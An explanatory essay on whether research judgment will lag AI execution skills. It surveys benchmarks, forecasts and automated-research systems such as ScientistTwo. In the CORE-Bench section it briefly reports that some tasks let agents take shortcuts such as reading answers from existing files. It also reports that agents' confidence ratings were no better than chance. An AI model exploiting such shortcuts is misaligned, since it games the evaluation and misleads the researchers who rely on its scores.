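# Research judgment and taste as the last alignment research skill AI acquires

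## The claim and the parts of research work

Many people who expect AI systems to take over AI alignment research expect judgment to be the last research skill those systems acquire. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to notice when they do not. Research judgment, or research taste, is the ability to make good open-ended decisions, such as which question to study, which experiment to run, what a result shows, and when to stop. The rest is execution, which is work towards a goal somebody has already set, such as writing code, finding and summarising papers, and running and debugging experiments.

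A small team might want to know whether it can catch a language model lying by reading the model's internal activity instead of the text it produces. The work, from question to write-up, might go like this.

| What the team does | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Picks lie detection over a dozen other questions it could study | Judgment |
| Finds and summarises earlier papers on lie detectors | Execution |
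| Decides to compare lies with honest mistakes, so that a detector cannot succeed merely by spotting false sentences | Judgment |
| Predicts which versions of the experiment will fail, and skips them | Judgment |
| Writes the code, builds the dataset, trains the detector, fixes the crashes | Execution |
| Sees the detector catch most lies on familiar topics and few on new ones, and works out what it has really learned to detect | Judgment |
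| Gives up on this design after two repairs fail | Judgment |
| Draws the figures and drafts the text | Execution |
| Settles how broad a claim the evidence supports | Judgment |

Judgment accounts for six of the nine rows, but probably for a much smaller share of working time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers about AI research and development in general for the research institute Epoch AI. Six of them stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their accounts suggested that these are quick compared with building what the plan requires. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, and senior people still did a lot of both. An AI system that only executes plans could therefore save a team most of its hours, but the team would still have to decide which work is worth doing.

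### Five kinds of decision

Problem selection, the choice of which question to work on, is the part of research that a researcher gets the least practice at. Olah (2021) points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether a choice was good. Many of Olah's exercises work around this delay, such as asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 and then discussing the disagreements.

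Once the question is fixed, the researcher designs an experiment, which takes skill in finding a comparison whose outcome depends on which explanation is true, as with the lies and honest mistakes above. Predicting results is a closely related skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems against human experts, treats prediction as a way to experiment well, because a researcher who can foresee an outcome doesn't need to run the experiment and can save the computing time for cases that are still uncertain.

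Judging what a result shows means asking whether an improvement is larger than the difference between two runs of the same experiment, and whether a more mundane explanation would fit. The last kind of decision is whether to abandon an approach. Olah puts attachment to one direction first among the ways research taste fails. People often start on a problem because of circumstance and then find it hard to leave. Olah suggests that researchers take a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask which one they would choose if they were starting afresh.

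Not everyone who writes about research taste means all five parts. Olah's 2021 note defines it most narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah also includes choosing good ways to attack a problem, and says taste is probably harder to develop than technique, such as training models and programming well. The broadest usage covers every intuition and judgment that guides a researcher in open-ended decisions with no obvious route to the right answer, including which odd results deserve a second look. People who use the term this way sometimes divide it into strategic taste, for choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, for choosing how to go about it. Tactical choices can bring feedback within hours or days, while feedback on strategic choices comes only after months.

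Jaffe and Sherburn name three parts: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. They measure the last two, which together make up experimental taste, and give every participant the problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of three: choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. It classes choosing what to read as judgment but finding and summarising the papers as execution, and it leaves out interpreting results.

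These differences matter when someone claims that AI has or lacks research taste. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. That result is a failure of taste under Olah's 2021 definition but a success under a definition centred on experiments.

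### Terms for measuring AI research

A research agent is a language model with tools, memory and computing time, so that it can carry out research steps by itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A task is verifiable if a program can score the result quickly and reliably. Measuring the imagined lie detector's accuracy on a labelled dataset is verifiable, but judging whether lie detection was worth studying is not. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge AI safety research proposals, notes that many questions in the field are similarly hard to verify.

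Verifiability affects training as well as measurement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can produce these scores in bulk for code, but to score research proposals they have to ask people, wait for the research to happen, or rely on another model's ratings.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure, and forecasters rely heavily on it. But the tasks used to measure it leave out much of research work. Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), gives the example of coordinating five projects at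 once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

### Who has put the skills in this order

Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), rates writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier for AI to take over than setting a research direction and analysing results, because the last two require deep reasoning in new situations. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation.

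Other researchers have since reduced this to a split between engineering and non-engineering work, which leaves out Owen's middle group of uncertain tasks. That group included the detailed planning of experiments as well as two kinds of engineering, making systems run efficiently and organising training across many machines. So the 2024 interviews did not rank all judgment as harder to automate than all execution. Eight people's expectations are also weak evidence about timing. Only two of them thought that agents would implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years, but Jaffe and Sherburn's test, published about two years later, relies on an agent that does this on a single processor.

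Epoch AI's 2026 division of the work is much finer, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Its researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and they divided tasks that need taste more finely because people disagree most about those. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, and they describe the ratings as quite subjective.

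The best-known statement of the order comes from the AI 2027 scenario, an April 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), its companion piece on what happens after AI masters coding, divides AI research into experiment implementation and experiment selection, which includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect implementation to be easier to automate because a lot of code already exists to learn from, and because code is easier to evaluate than a choice of experiment, which lets developers generate more training data.

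Their forecast moves from a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human coder at much greater speed and lower cost, to a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the same for the whole research job. A complete researcher can code, so by definition the coder cannot arrive after the researcher, and the forecast is about the size of the gap between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance of no gap at all. Otherwise, they expected people working without AI help to need about four years to close it, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. With the AI coders helping, their median estimate fell to 0.3 years.

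In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, two of the forecasters estimated that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier AI company. It might still lack the taste of the best researchers.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecasting model from the same circle, keeps the two stages. In the first, AI replaces a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it comes to match the top human researcher at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI judgment is at the start, and how fast that judgment improves, so the stage can be short if judgment starts high. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that one forecaster had raised an estimate of how fast AI taste improves because of early results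 from P-Zero Research, Jaffe and Sherburn's organisation. Another took the same results as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too, which makes sense only if the two skills tend to improve together.

### Three claims under one name

"Judgment comes last" can mean three things, and people slide between them.

The weakest version of the claim is that current AI systems fall further short of experts in judgment than in execution. Tests of these systems can settle this, and the answer may be different for choosing a question than for designing an experiment.

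A stronger claim is that judgment will be the last research skill to reach expert level. This does not follow from a lag today, since a skill that starts behind can improve faster. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of experimental taste has doubled every three months since December 2025. To be last, judgment would also have to reach expert level after every other research skill, including awkward engineering such as keeping a large training cluster running. Whether it does can depend on which expert is the standard, since an AI system might pass the median researcher's judgment early and take much longer to pass the best researcher's.

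The strongest version of the claim is that judgment will lag by years. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, full research ability arrives only months after coding, so they accept a similar order but not a long delay. The length of the delay matters most to anyone planning for the transition. Human scientists could spend a gap of several years directing large teams of AI agents, but would hardly have time to reorganise in four months.

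### What the argument needs

Stated in full, the case for a lasting lag has four premises.

1. **Judgment is a separate skill.** If choosing well and executing well both come from a general ability to keep a long task on course, they should improve together. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a version of this, in which a great engineer and a great scientist differ mainly in what they know. Some forecasters do without the distinction: METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills.

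2. **AI is worse at it than at execution.** The evidence varies with the part of judgment. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's test beat the expert baseline at experimental taste. In Baig and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of pairs of proposals, where guessing would give 50%.

3. **The gap is not an artefact of measurement.** Programs can score code, while people usually have to score judgment, and people disagree. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with their benchmark's answers 77% of the time, even after discussion and the removal of uncertain cases. A low score can therefore reflect a different opinion as well as a bad one. The distortion can also run the other way: Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks, which they made easy to verify, may flatter AI systems.

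4. **The causes of the gap will persist.** Scarce data and slow feedback explain a lag today, but developers may find ways around both. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training exercises such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and concede that reliable answers for such exercises may be hard to obtain. They put 30% on the possibility that the gap is a scientific problem needing new methods, and 55% on the possibility that better training environments would close it, in some cases at a much higher computing cost. The claim that judgment lags now can do without this premise. The claim that it will lag by years depends on it almost entirely, because AI systems that already write the code would be helping to remove the causes.

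## What AI research agents do well when the goal and the score are given

The claim that AI is worse at judgment than at execution requires a measure of how well it executes. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which someone else has already chosen the goal and the scoring method. Agents did poorly on several of these tests in 2024, but by 2026 they had almost no room left to improve on one of them.

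### The 2024 tests and what became of them

MLE-bench tests engineering with 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisers publish a dataset and a metric and entrants compete for the best score. An agent trains models on the data and submits predictions, which a program scores. Jaffe and Sherburn, who later built TasteVal, co-authored MLE-bench. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that MLE-bench and its successors mostly measure whether an agent finishes the task, and leave out qualities such as careful verification and awareness of uncertainty.

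RE-Bench, from METR, compares AI agents with human experts on AI research engineering under the same time limit. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours. The agents made fast early progress and then stalled, while people kept finding improvements. That comparison used 2024 models, and the time horizons METR measures have lengthened a great deal since, so agents probably now stay ahead of people for much longer.

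CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results. In its hardest version, the agent gets the paper's code and data but has to work out how to install and run the software, then answer questions about the output. The best agent scored about 20% when the benchmark came out. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's developers in December 2025, reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 95%.

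The same model had scored 42% in the developers' own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and dropping one that nobody could reproduce any more added the other 17 points. So some of what looked like weak execution in 2025 was poor tooling and faulty grading. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the cost of the whole run as $87.

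Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then searched the agents' logs for more faults. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On their corrected set of 39 tasks, the top agent scored 100%. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 further tasks, most of them from fields the original benchmark had left out, such as physics and engineering. Reproducing a paper in practice is still harder, because the benchmark includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires only particular results, not the whole paper.

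Nadgir and colleagues also had five agents rate their confidence after each attempt. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but rated their confidence at 32% on average, and their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Knowing whether to trust a result is part of research judgment, and the agents were much worse at it than at the tasks themselves.

Agents also do much worse when they have to reach a published finding without relying mainly on the original code. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover results in ten scientific fields. The best agent averaged 21.5, a performance the paper describes as far from reliable.

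### Scores for separate stages of research

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, October 2025) evaluated 57 agents with a suite of more than 2,400 problems in four groups: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery, where the agent takes a project from an idea to a written report. It found meaningful progress on some parts of research but concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance as a whole. Its assessment of coding soon became outdated, because one of the suite's three coding benchmarks was a version of CORE-Bench Hard, which that benchmark's developers declared solved about two months later.

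Researchers ranging from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students wrote the 82 tasks in Wang and colleagues' June 2026 suite, drawing on their own experience of working with agents. Wang and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The best, Opus 4.7 in a minimal scaffold, passed 68.3% of the tasks.

| Category | Examples of what the agent must do | Best combination | Average of all 16 |
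|---|---|---|---|
| Mindset | Disagree with a bad instruction, recognise a dead end | 76.9% | 67% |
| Interaction | Use existing tools, work with people | 76.2% | 66% |
| Context | Identify a paper's real contribution, assess whether data are valid | 64.7% | 51% |
| Hands-on | Write code, set up experiments, process data | 57.1% | 51% |

The suite is a poor guide to the order in which AI acquires skills, even though the best combination reversed the expected order by doing worst at execution and best at a kind of judgment. Its contributors looked for tasks that people find easy and agents get wrong, so the score in each category depends partly on how good they were at finding such tasks. The categories are also small. Judging from the percentages, there are 13 mindset tasks and 14 hands-on ones, so a single task moves either score by seven or eight points.

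In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose experimental results all end in the same decimal digits, a strong sign that somebody made them up. Only one of the 16 combinations noticed this. Most of the others reported relatively minor reproducibility problems instead.

### Systems that write whole papers

The AI Scientist was among the first systems to attempt the entire research process. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. In 2025 one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have a lower bar than the main conference, which would probably have rejected the paper. The developers of a later system ran three papers by the AI Scientist's second version through two automated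 reviewers, and the average ratings were 2.0 and 2.5 out of 10.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes that later system, which Google built and ran on 107 problems from papers accepted at three top machine-learning conferences. For each problem, the system lists the weaknesses of the published method, generates ideas for fixing them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tries the top ideas on a small part of the benchmark, discards those that do clearly worse than the published method, tunes the borderline ones and runs the remaining ideas on the full benchmark. In later rounds, it uses the record of successes and failures to generate new ideas. Once it has a successful method, it removes components one at a time to see which matter, writes a paper, and runs extra experiments to answer an AI reviewer's criticisms. Each problem takes about two and a half days and costs about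 $3,800.

ScientistTwo beat the published best result on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. Some of the smaller gains may be partly luck, because the system chooses its best idea using the same benchmark on which it reports results.

ScientistTwo's papers are harder to assess than its scores. Nam and colleagues used one AI reviewer to improve the drafts and a second, which played no part in development, to check them. The second reviewer accepted 72% of the 86 papers. For problems from ICML 2026 spotlight papers, a selection of the conference's accepted work, it accepted 69% of ScientistTwo's papers and 97% of the human ones. Nine experienced researchers also read 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and rated them as good as the human papers overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of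 baselines and benchmarks, but rated the human papers very slightly higher on the soundness of the method.

These tests and systems differ in how much of the research people had settled beforehand.

| Test or system | Who chose the question | Who or what graded the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Competition organisers | A program, using the competition's metric |
| CORE-Bench | Authors of the published papers | A program, with corrections by hand |
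| RE-Bench | METR | A program |
| AstaBench | Its developers, often from real users' requests | Programs and language models |
| *Act As a Real Researcher* | Researchers, from their own experience | Test scripts |
| ScientistTwo | Authors of the published papers | The papers' own metrics, AI reviewers, and people for 33 papers |
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a topic people gave it | Human workshop reviewers |

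The AI Scientist had the most freedom to choose its question and produced the least impressive result by current standards, though it is also the oldest of the whole-paper systems here. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a newer system that picks its own problems, mostly in theoretical fields. Other agents review its results and a proof checker covers some of the claims, but human review is incomplete, so its success is much harder to judge than a benchmark score.

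ScientistTwo designs experiments and abandons ideas, both of which require judgment. But it can make many of these decisions by comparing scores, because the original papers had already defined what counts as an improvement.

### Shallow and deep improvements

Beating a published result need not take a deep idea. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. The low apples are shallow optimisations, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a faster software library. The high ones are deeper ideas, which need theoretical insight, a new design or a technique carried over from another field. If all the apples count as 1, the share still on the tree is

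$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x is the effort that humans (H) and agents (A) put in, and r is how fast each finds apples. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so only human effort shrinks the second.

This is why running an agent twice does not give twice the gain. Suppose half the apples are within reach and one run finds 95% of those. The first run picks 47.5% of all the apples. A second run picks 95% of the low apples that remain, which is about 2.4% of the original total. A person can reach the whole tree, so each stretch of human work removes the same proportion of whatever is left. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work would, but that running the agent again would not add a second week's worth.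 The figure is rough, and elsewhere in the piece they put it at around a month, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

Much of that evidence comes from small, well-measured problems. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new training algorithm called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two of the contributions credited to AI systems saved about 1% each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar training program over two days. About 20 helped, for a total gain of 11%, including adjusted constants and a different random seed. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. The speedrun results can't establish that agents have fewer deep ideas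 than people do, because only four records are credited to AI and many of the human ones were shallow too.

Shallow changes can also raise scores a lot. Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that tunes existing code. They examined AutoSOTA's changes to five ICLR papers and found only configuration edits of a few lines at most, with no new algorithmic component. On the four of these papers that ScientistTwo also improved, AutoSOTA's average gain was 7.2%, compared with 3.8% for ScientistTwo. Across the wider set of problems, however, ScientistTwo did much better.

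A different result from Nam and colleagues is a reason to doubt that current agents run out of improvements over repeated runs as quickly as the apple-picking model implies. They gave ScientistTwo a problem in how language models split text into units, then twice had it improve its own solution. The successive gains were 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%, whereas the model would predict a collapse after the first run. The result and the model may be compatible, because ScientistTwo stops searching once it has enough successful ideas, so its first run may have left many easy improvements unfound. The result also comes from a single problem, which Nam and colleagues use as a showcase.

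A more basic limit is that the model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can reach, so it can't be used to predict which ideas are too deep for AI. Cunningham and Shetty expect each stronger generation of agents to reach higher apples, and their examples date from March 2026 or earlier.

An agent can make up for poor judgment by trying more things when each trial takes little computing time and the score is reliable. *DeepScientist* (2025) describes a system that generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them, using more than 20,000 graphics-processor hours. It beat the best human-designed methods on three tasks, by 183.7%, 1.9% and 7.9%. A researcher with good taste would hope to get there with far fewer experiments. Such an inefficient search was feasible because each test took an average of less than 20 processor-hours. It would not be feasible if each test meant training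 a large model, which is why Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents will find it relatively hard to improve pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a language model.

More trials do not help if the agent is searching in the wrong place. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), an agent worked on improving a search system for telecom support tickets. Over 17 runs it produced a single model that ranked the right ticket first 34.3% of the time, better than a combination of several models. The company's existing human-designed system reached 38.0%, using components the agent never tried, including a second model to re-rank the results. The agent was good at tuning the kind of system it had settled on, but it did not question whether to build a different kind.

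Many research questions have no score for an agent to optimize. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises this objection to the benchmarks, and it is the reason for shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

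## Choosing which question to study

A researcher has to choose a question before there is any score to improve, and the choice is unusually hard to grade. Feedback is slow and ambiguous. If the project fails, the cause may be poor execution rather than the choice of question, and nobody learns what the rejected questions would have yielded. In AI safety, the feedback may never come. Baig and colleagues point out that research on AI systems that pursue unintended aims often depends on forecasts about future systems, which can't yet be checked.

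Tests of how well AI systems choose problems therefore need a stand-in for the right answer. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid needing one by fixing the problem in advance, while TastyBench uses how fast papers gain citations. The three tests below use either experts' preferences or the papers researchers later published. SnyderBench is Hall and Myers' test in political science.

| Test | What the AI system does | Stand-in for the right answer |
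|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Picks the better of two AI safety proposals | The preference of a researcher who felt confident about both |
| SnyderBench | Proposes a study of American politics | Graders' choice between the proposal and a condensed published paper |
| IdeaTaste | Writes proposals using the literature up to 2025 | The papers the same research community released in 2026 |

### Choosing between AI safety proposals

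To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each proposal. One question was why defences that score well on a benchmark still fail against new attacks in practice. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI graders, cut these to three. The final set had 45 questions and 135 AI-written proposals.

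Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored each proposal, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher working independently shared the preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the first filters. This left 92 pairs.

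The 77% figure for human agreement comes from comparing the confident researcher's preferences on those pairs with the scores of researchers outside that discussion. It is only an estimate because often no single outsider had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to compare different outsiders' scores for the two proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both.

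An AI classified the causes of 129 disagreements between researchers. It attributed 17% to carelessness, where one researcher had misread the proposal, 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but two competent researchers may still weigh novelty differently without either being wrong.

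Each of the 19 models judged every pair in both orders, with and without the original question. Scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with Fable 5 the highest. Baig and colleagues put the error bars at roughly 10 points either way, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and narrowly. The ranking of the others means little. For example, Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than the much stronger Opus 5, but its score fell to 40% without four proposals that recur in many pairs.

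Fable 5 also did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions, not far below the human figure of 76%. On the 18 same-question pairs, it scored 31%. Human raters and models were both instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, since all of them answered it well enough, but the models often favoured the more direct answer anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs.

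That failure has more to do with following instructions than with knowing what is worth studying, but it doesn't fully explain Fable 5's low score. Hiding the question also reduced its accuracy on the other 74 pairs from 69% to 61%, so its overall score would have been about 58% with the question hidden and 62% with it shown. Wording mattered more for Opus 5, which rose from 51% to 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own opinion instead of asking it to predict a particular researcher's opinion.

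In another experiment, which helps show what the models get wrong, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which more tractable and which more novel. They compared these ratings with the overall preferences of the models and of the researchers.

| Models' rating of | Correlation with the models' own preferences | Correlation with the researchers' preferences |
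|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose the proposals they judged important, but their judgments of importance had little to do with the researchers' choices. They were much better at spotting the novelty that researchers seemed to reward, but gave it almost no weight. If that holds up on a larger sample, part of the gap between models and researchers is a difference in priorities, which developers could probably correct more easily than an inability to tell good proposals from bad.

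### Whether the human comparison is fair

Some readers of the results considered the comparison unfair because the researchers discussed their ratings with a partner and the models did not. Among ratings given with strong confidence, discussion raised agreement with outsiders from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two partners' separate scores gave only 57% agreement, so the partners must have learned something from each other.

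The benchmark's developers replied that every model they tested can reason before it answers, and that a capable model should benefit more from that reasoning than from a staged debate. More reasoning did help Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. But Fable 5 was the only model to improve in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried, so the reply is weaker for the other models. The developers also accepted that it would be more exact to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their ratings. A researcher working alone for a few minutes might not beat Fable 5.

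The test is also limited as a measure of problem selection because the overall score covers the whole proposal, including the plan of work. The instructions suggested averaging the quality of the question and the approach by default. A model could recognise the better question and still lose the point because the researcher disliked the experiments.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals, which they judged the best of 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship. The selectors did not know that AI had written them. One proposal ranked last and the other ranked 37th out of 74. Two proposals from an older system are limited evidence, but the middling rank shows that an AI-written proposal could compete with professional ones once people had picked it out of a large batch.

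### Questions and designs in political science

Unlike TASTE, SnyderBench separates the question from the design, so it can show a difference between the two. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, fifteen times each. As examples of good taste, the models received summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, Hall's former doctoral advisor. AI graders and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which.

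For each pair, the graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its design comparisons, according to the Chinese news report *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026).

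The same models did much worse at choosing questions. 杨 reports that no model released before 2026 won more than half of these comparisons, and that no OpenAI model has done so since. Astra 6.2, though very strong on design, did worse than some of OpenAI's cheaper models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did not.

Comparing the models with Snyder's published papers probably exaggerates the contrast. Many of the papers are decades old, and methods for establishing cause and effect have improved since, so a PhD candidate trained today may find an older design weak, but questions don't date in the same way. Hall and Myers also chose highly cited papers, whose questions turned out to interest other political scientists, while the models' side included their ordinary attempts as well as their best. Snyder's unpublished ideas would make a fairer comparison,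 and Hall and Myers say they would like to try that.

A more serious problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful target in a field like politics. They also wonder whether people value a research question partly because a human came up with it. The second idea is hard to support from this experiment because grading was blind, so graders would have had to guess which questions came from a human. Disagreement alone doesn't fully explain the results. If every grader had chosen at random, each model would have won about half the time, but most of them lost. The graders must have shared some preference, though it may have come mainly from the AI graders.

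### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026. The study's main scores do not use expert preferences.

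The comparison has two levels. For citations, the score depends on how far two reference lists overlap, measured as the number of works on both lists divided by the number on either. For ideas, a language model summarises each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model looks at the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper and decides, part by part, whether any of them agrees with it. Rarer kinds of agreement count for more, with each part weighted by

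$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of 2026 papers that agree on part $i$ with another 2026 paper. In machine learning systems, 43% of papers shared a motivation with another paper but only 4% shared an approach. An agreement on approach therefore counts almost four times as much as one on motivation.

The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with each other. By this measure, researchers in the same field matched only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas, so the AI proposals, at 18% of that level, matched roughly 2%.

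Giving agents more information or more attempts did not close the gap. Idea scores stayed far below the human level in all four versions of the experiment, in which agents knew only the definition of their field, had an assigned topic, saw a map of popular tasks and methods, or could read other agents' proposals. For two of the models, Zhong and colleagues also collected up to 17 times as many proposals, enough to match the number of human papers, but the scores levelled off well below the human level.

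Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is finding concrete approaches rather than directions. In the field of automated research, agents that were given topics and could see each other's work covered most of the tasks and methods in the human papers, and about half of the task-method combinations. Yet their ideas matched the human papers hardly any better than the ideas of agents without this help.

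One of the paper's examples concerns language models made of many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run at a time. Loading an expert that isn't already in fast memory takes time. A 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that picks experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal had the same problem and motivation, but it left the language model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need, so they could be loaded early. Another proposal from the same AI model did match the 2026 paper's approach.

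The detailed scores support the authors' conclusion less than the examples do. A "direction" here is a task paired with a method, which is far broader than a research question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored no higher than 18% of the human level in any field on the specific problem a paper addresses. Its best scores were 14% on approaches and under 4% on research plans. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, reached around a third of the human level on every part. Agents in this experiment found the right topics but missed the specific problems almost as badly as the approaches.

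The test also sets a higher bar for approaches than for problems, because a published approach has usually held up through months of experiments, and authors tend not to publish the ones that failed. The agents ran no experiments and had 20 steps to search the literature and write. The six models tested did not include Fable 5 or any other leading system.

### Value, agreement and conformity

The two November tests appear to contradict each other, partly because "design" in SnyderBench and "approach" in *IdeaTaste* mean different things. In SnyderBench, the recent models design studies well but choose questions badly, while *IdeaTaste* finds the main weakness in the approach. A design in SnyderBench is a way of isolating a cause, and a model can often build one by finding a new case for a known type of natural experiment. An approach in *IdeaTaste* is usually a new technique.

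The scoring rules differ even more. A convincing design that nobody else would have used can win in SnyderBench, but an equally good one gets no credit in *IdeaTaste* unless some researcher published it. The proposal to load experts early lost credit for being different, whether or not it would have worked. A separate study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories had a result closer to SnyderBench's. Its agents produced rigorous research that was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026).

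Zhong and colleagues note that a high matching score doesn't mean high quality. Matching even a weak 2026 paper counts, since its authors thought the problem worth pursuing. To see whether the unmatched proposals were any good, the team asked eleven reviewers to assess 192 unlabeled documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores but the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

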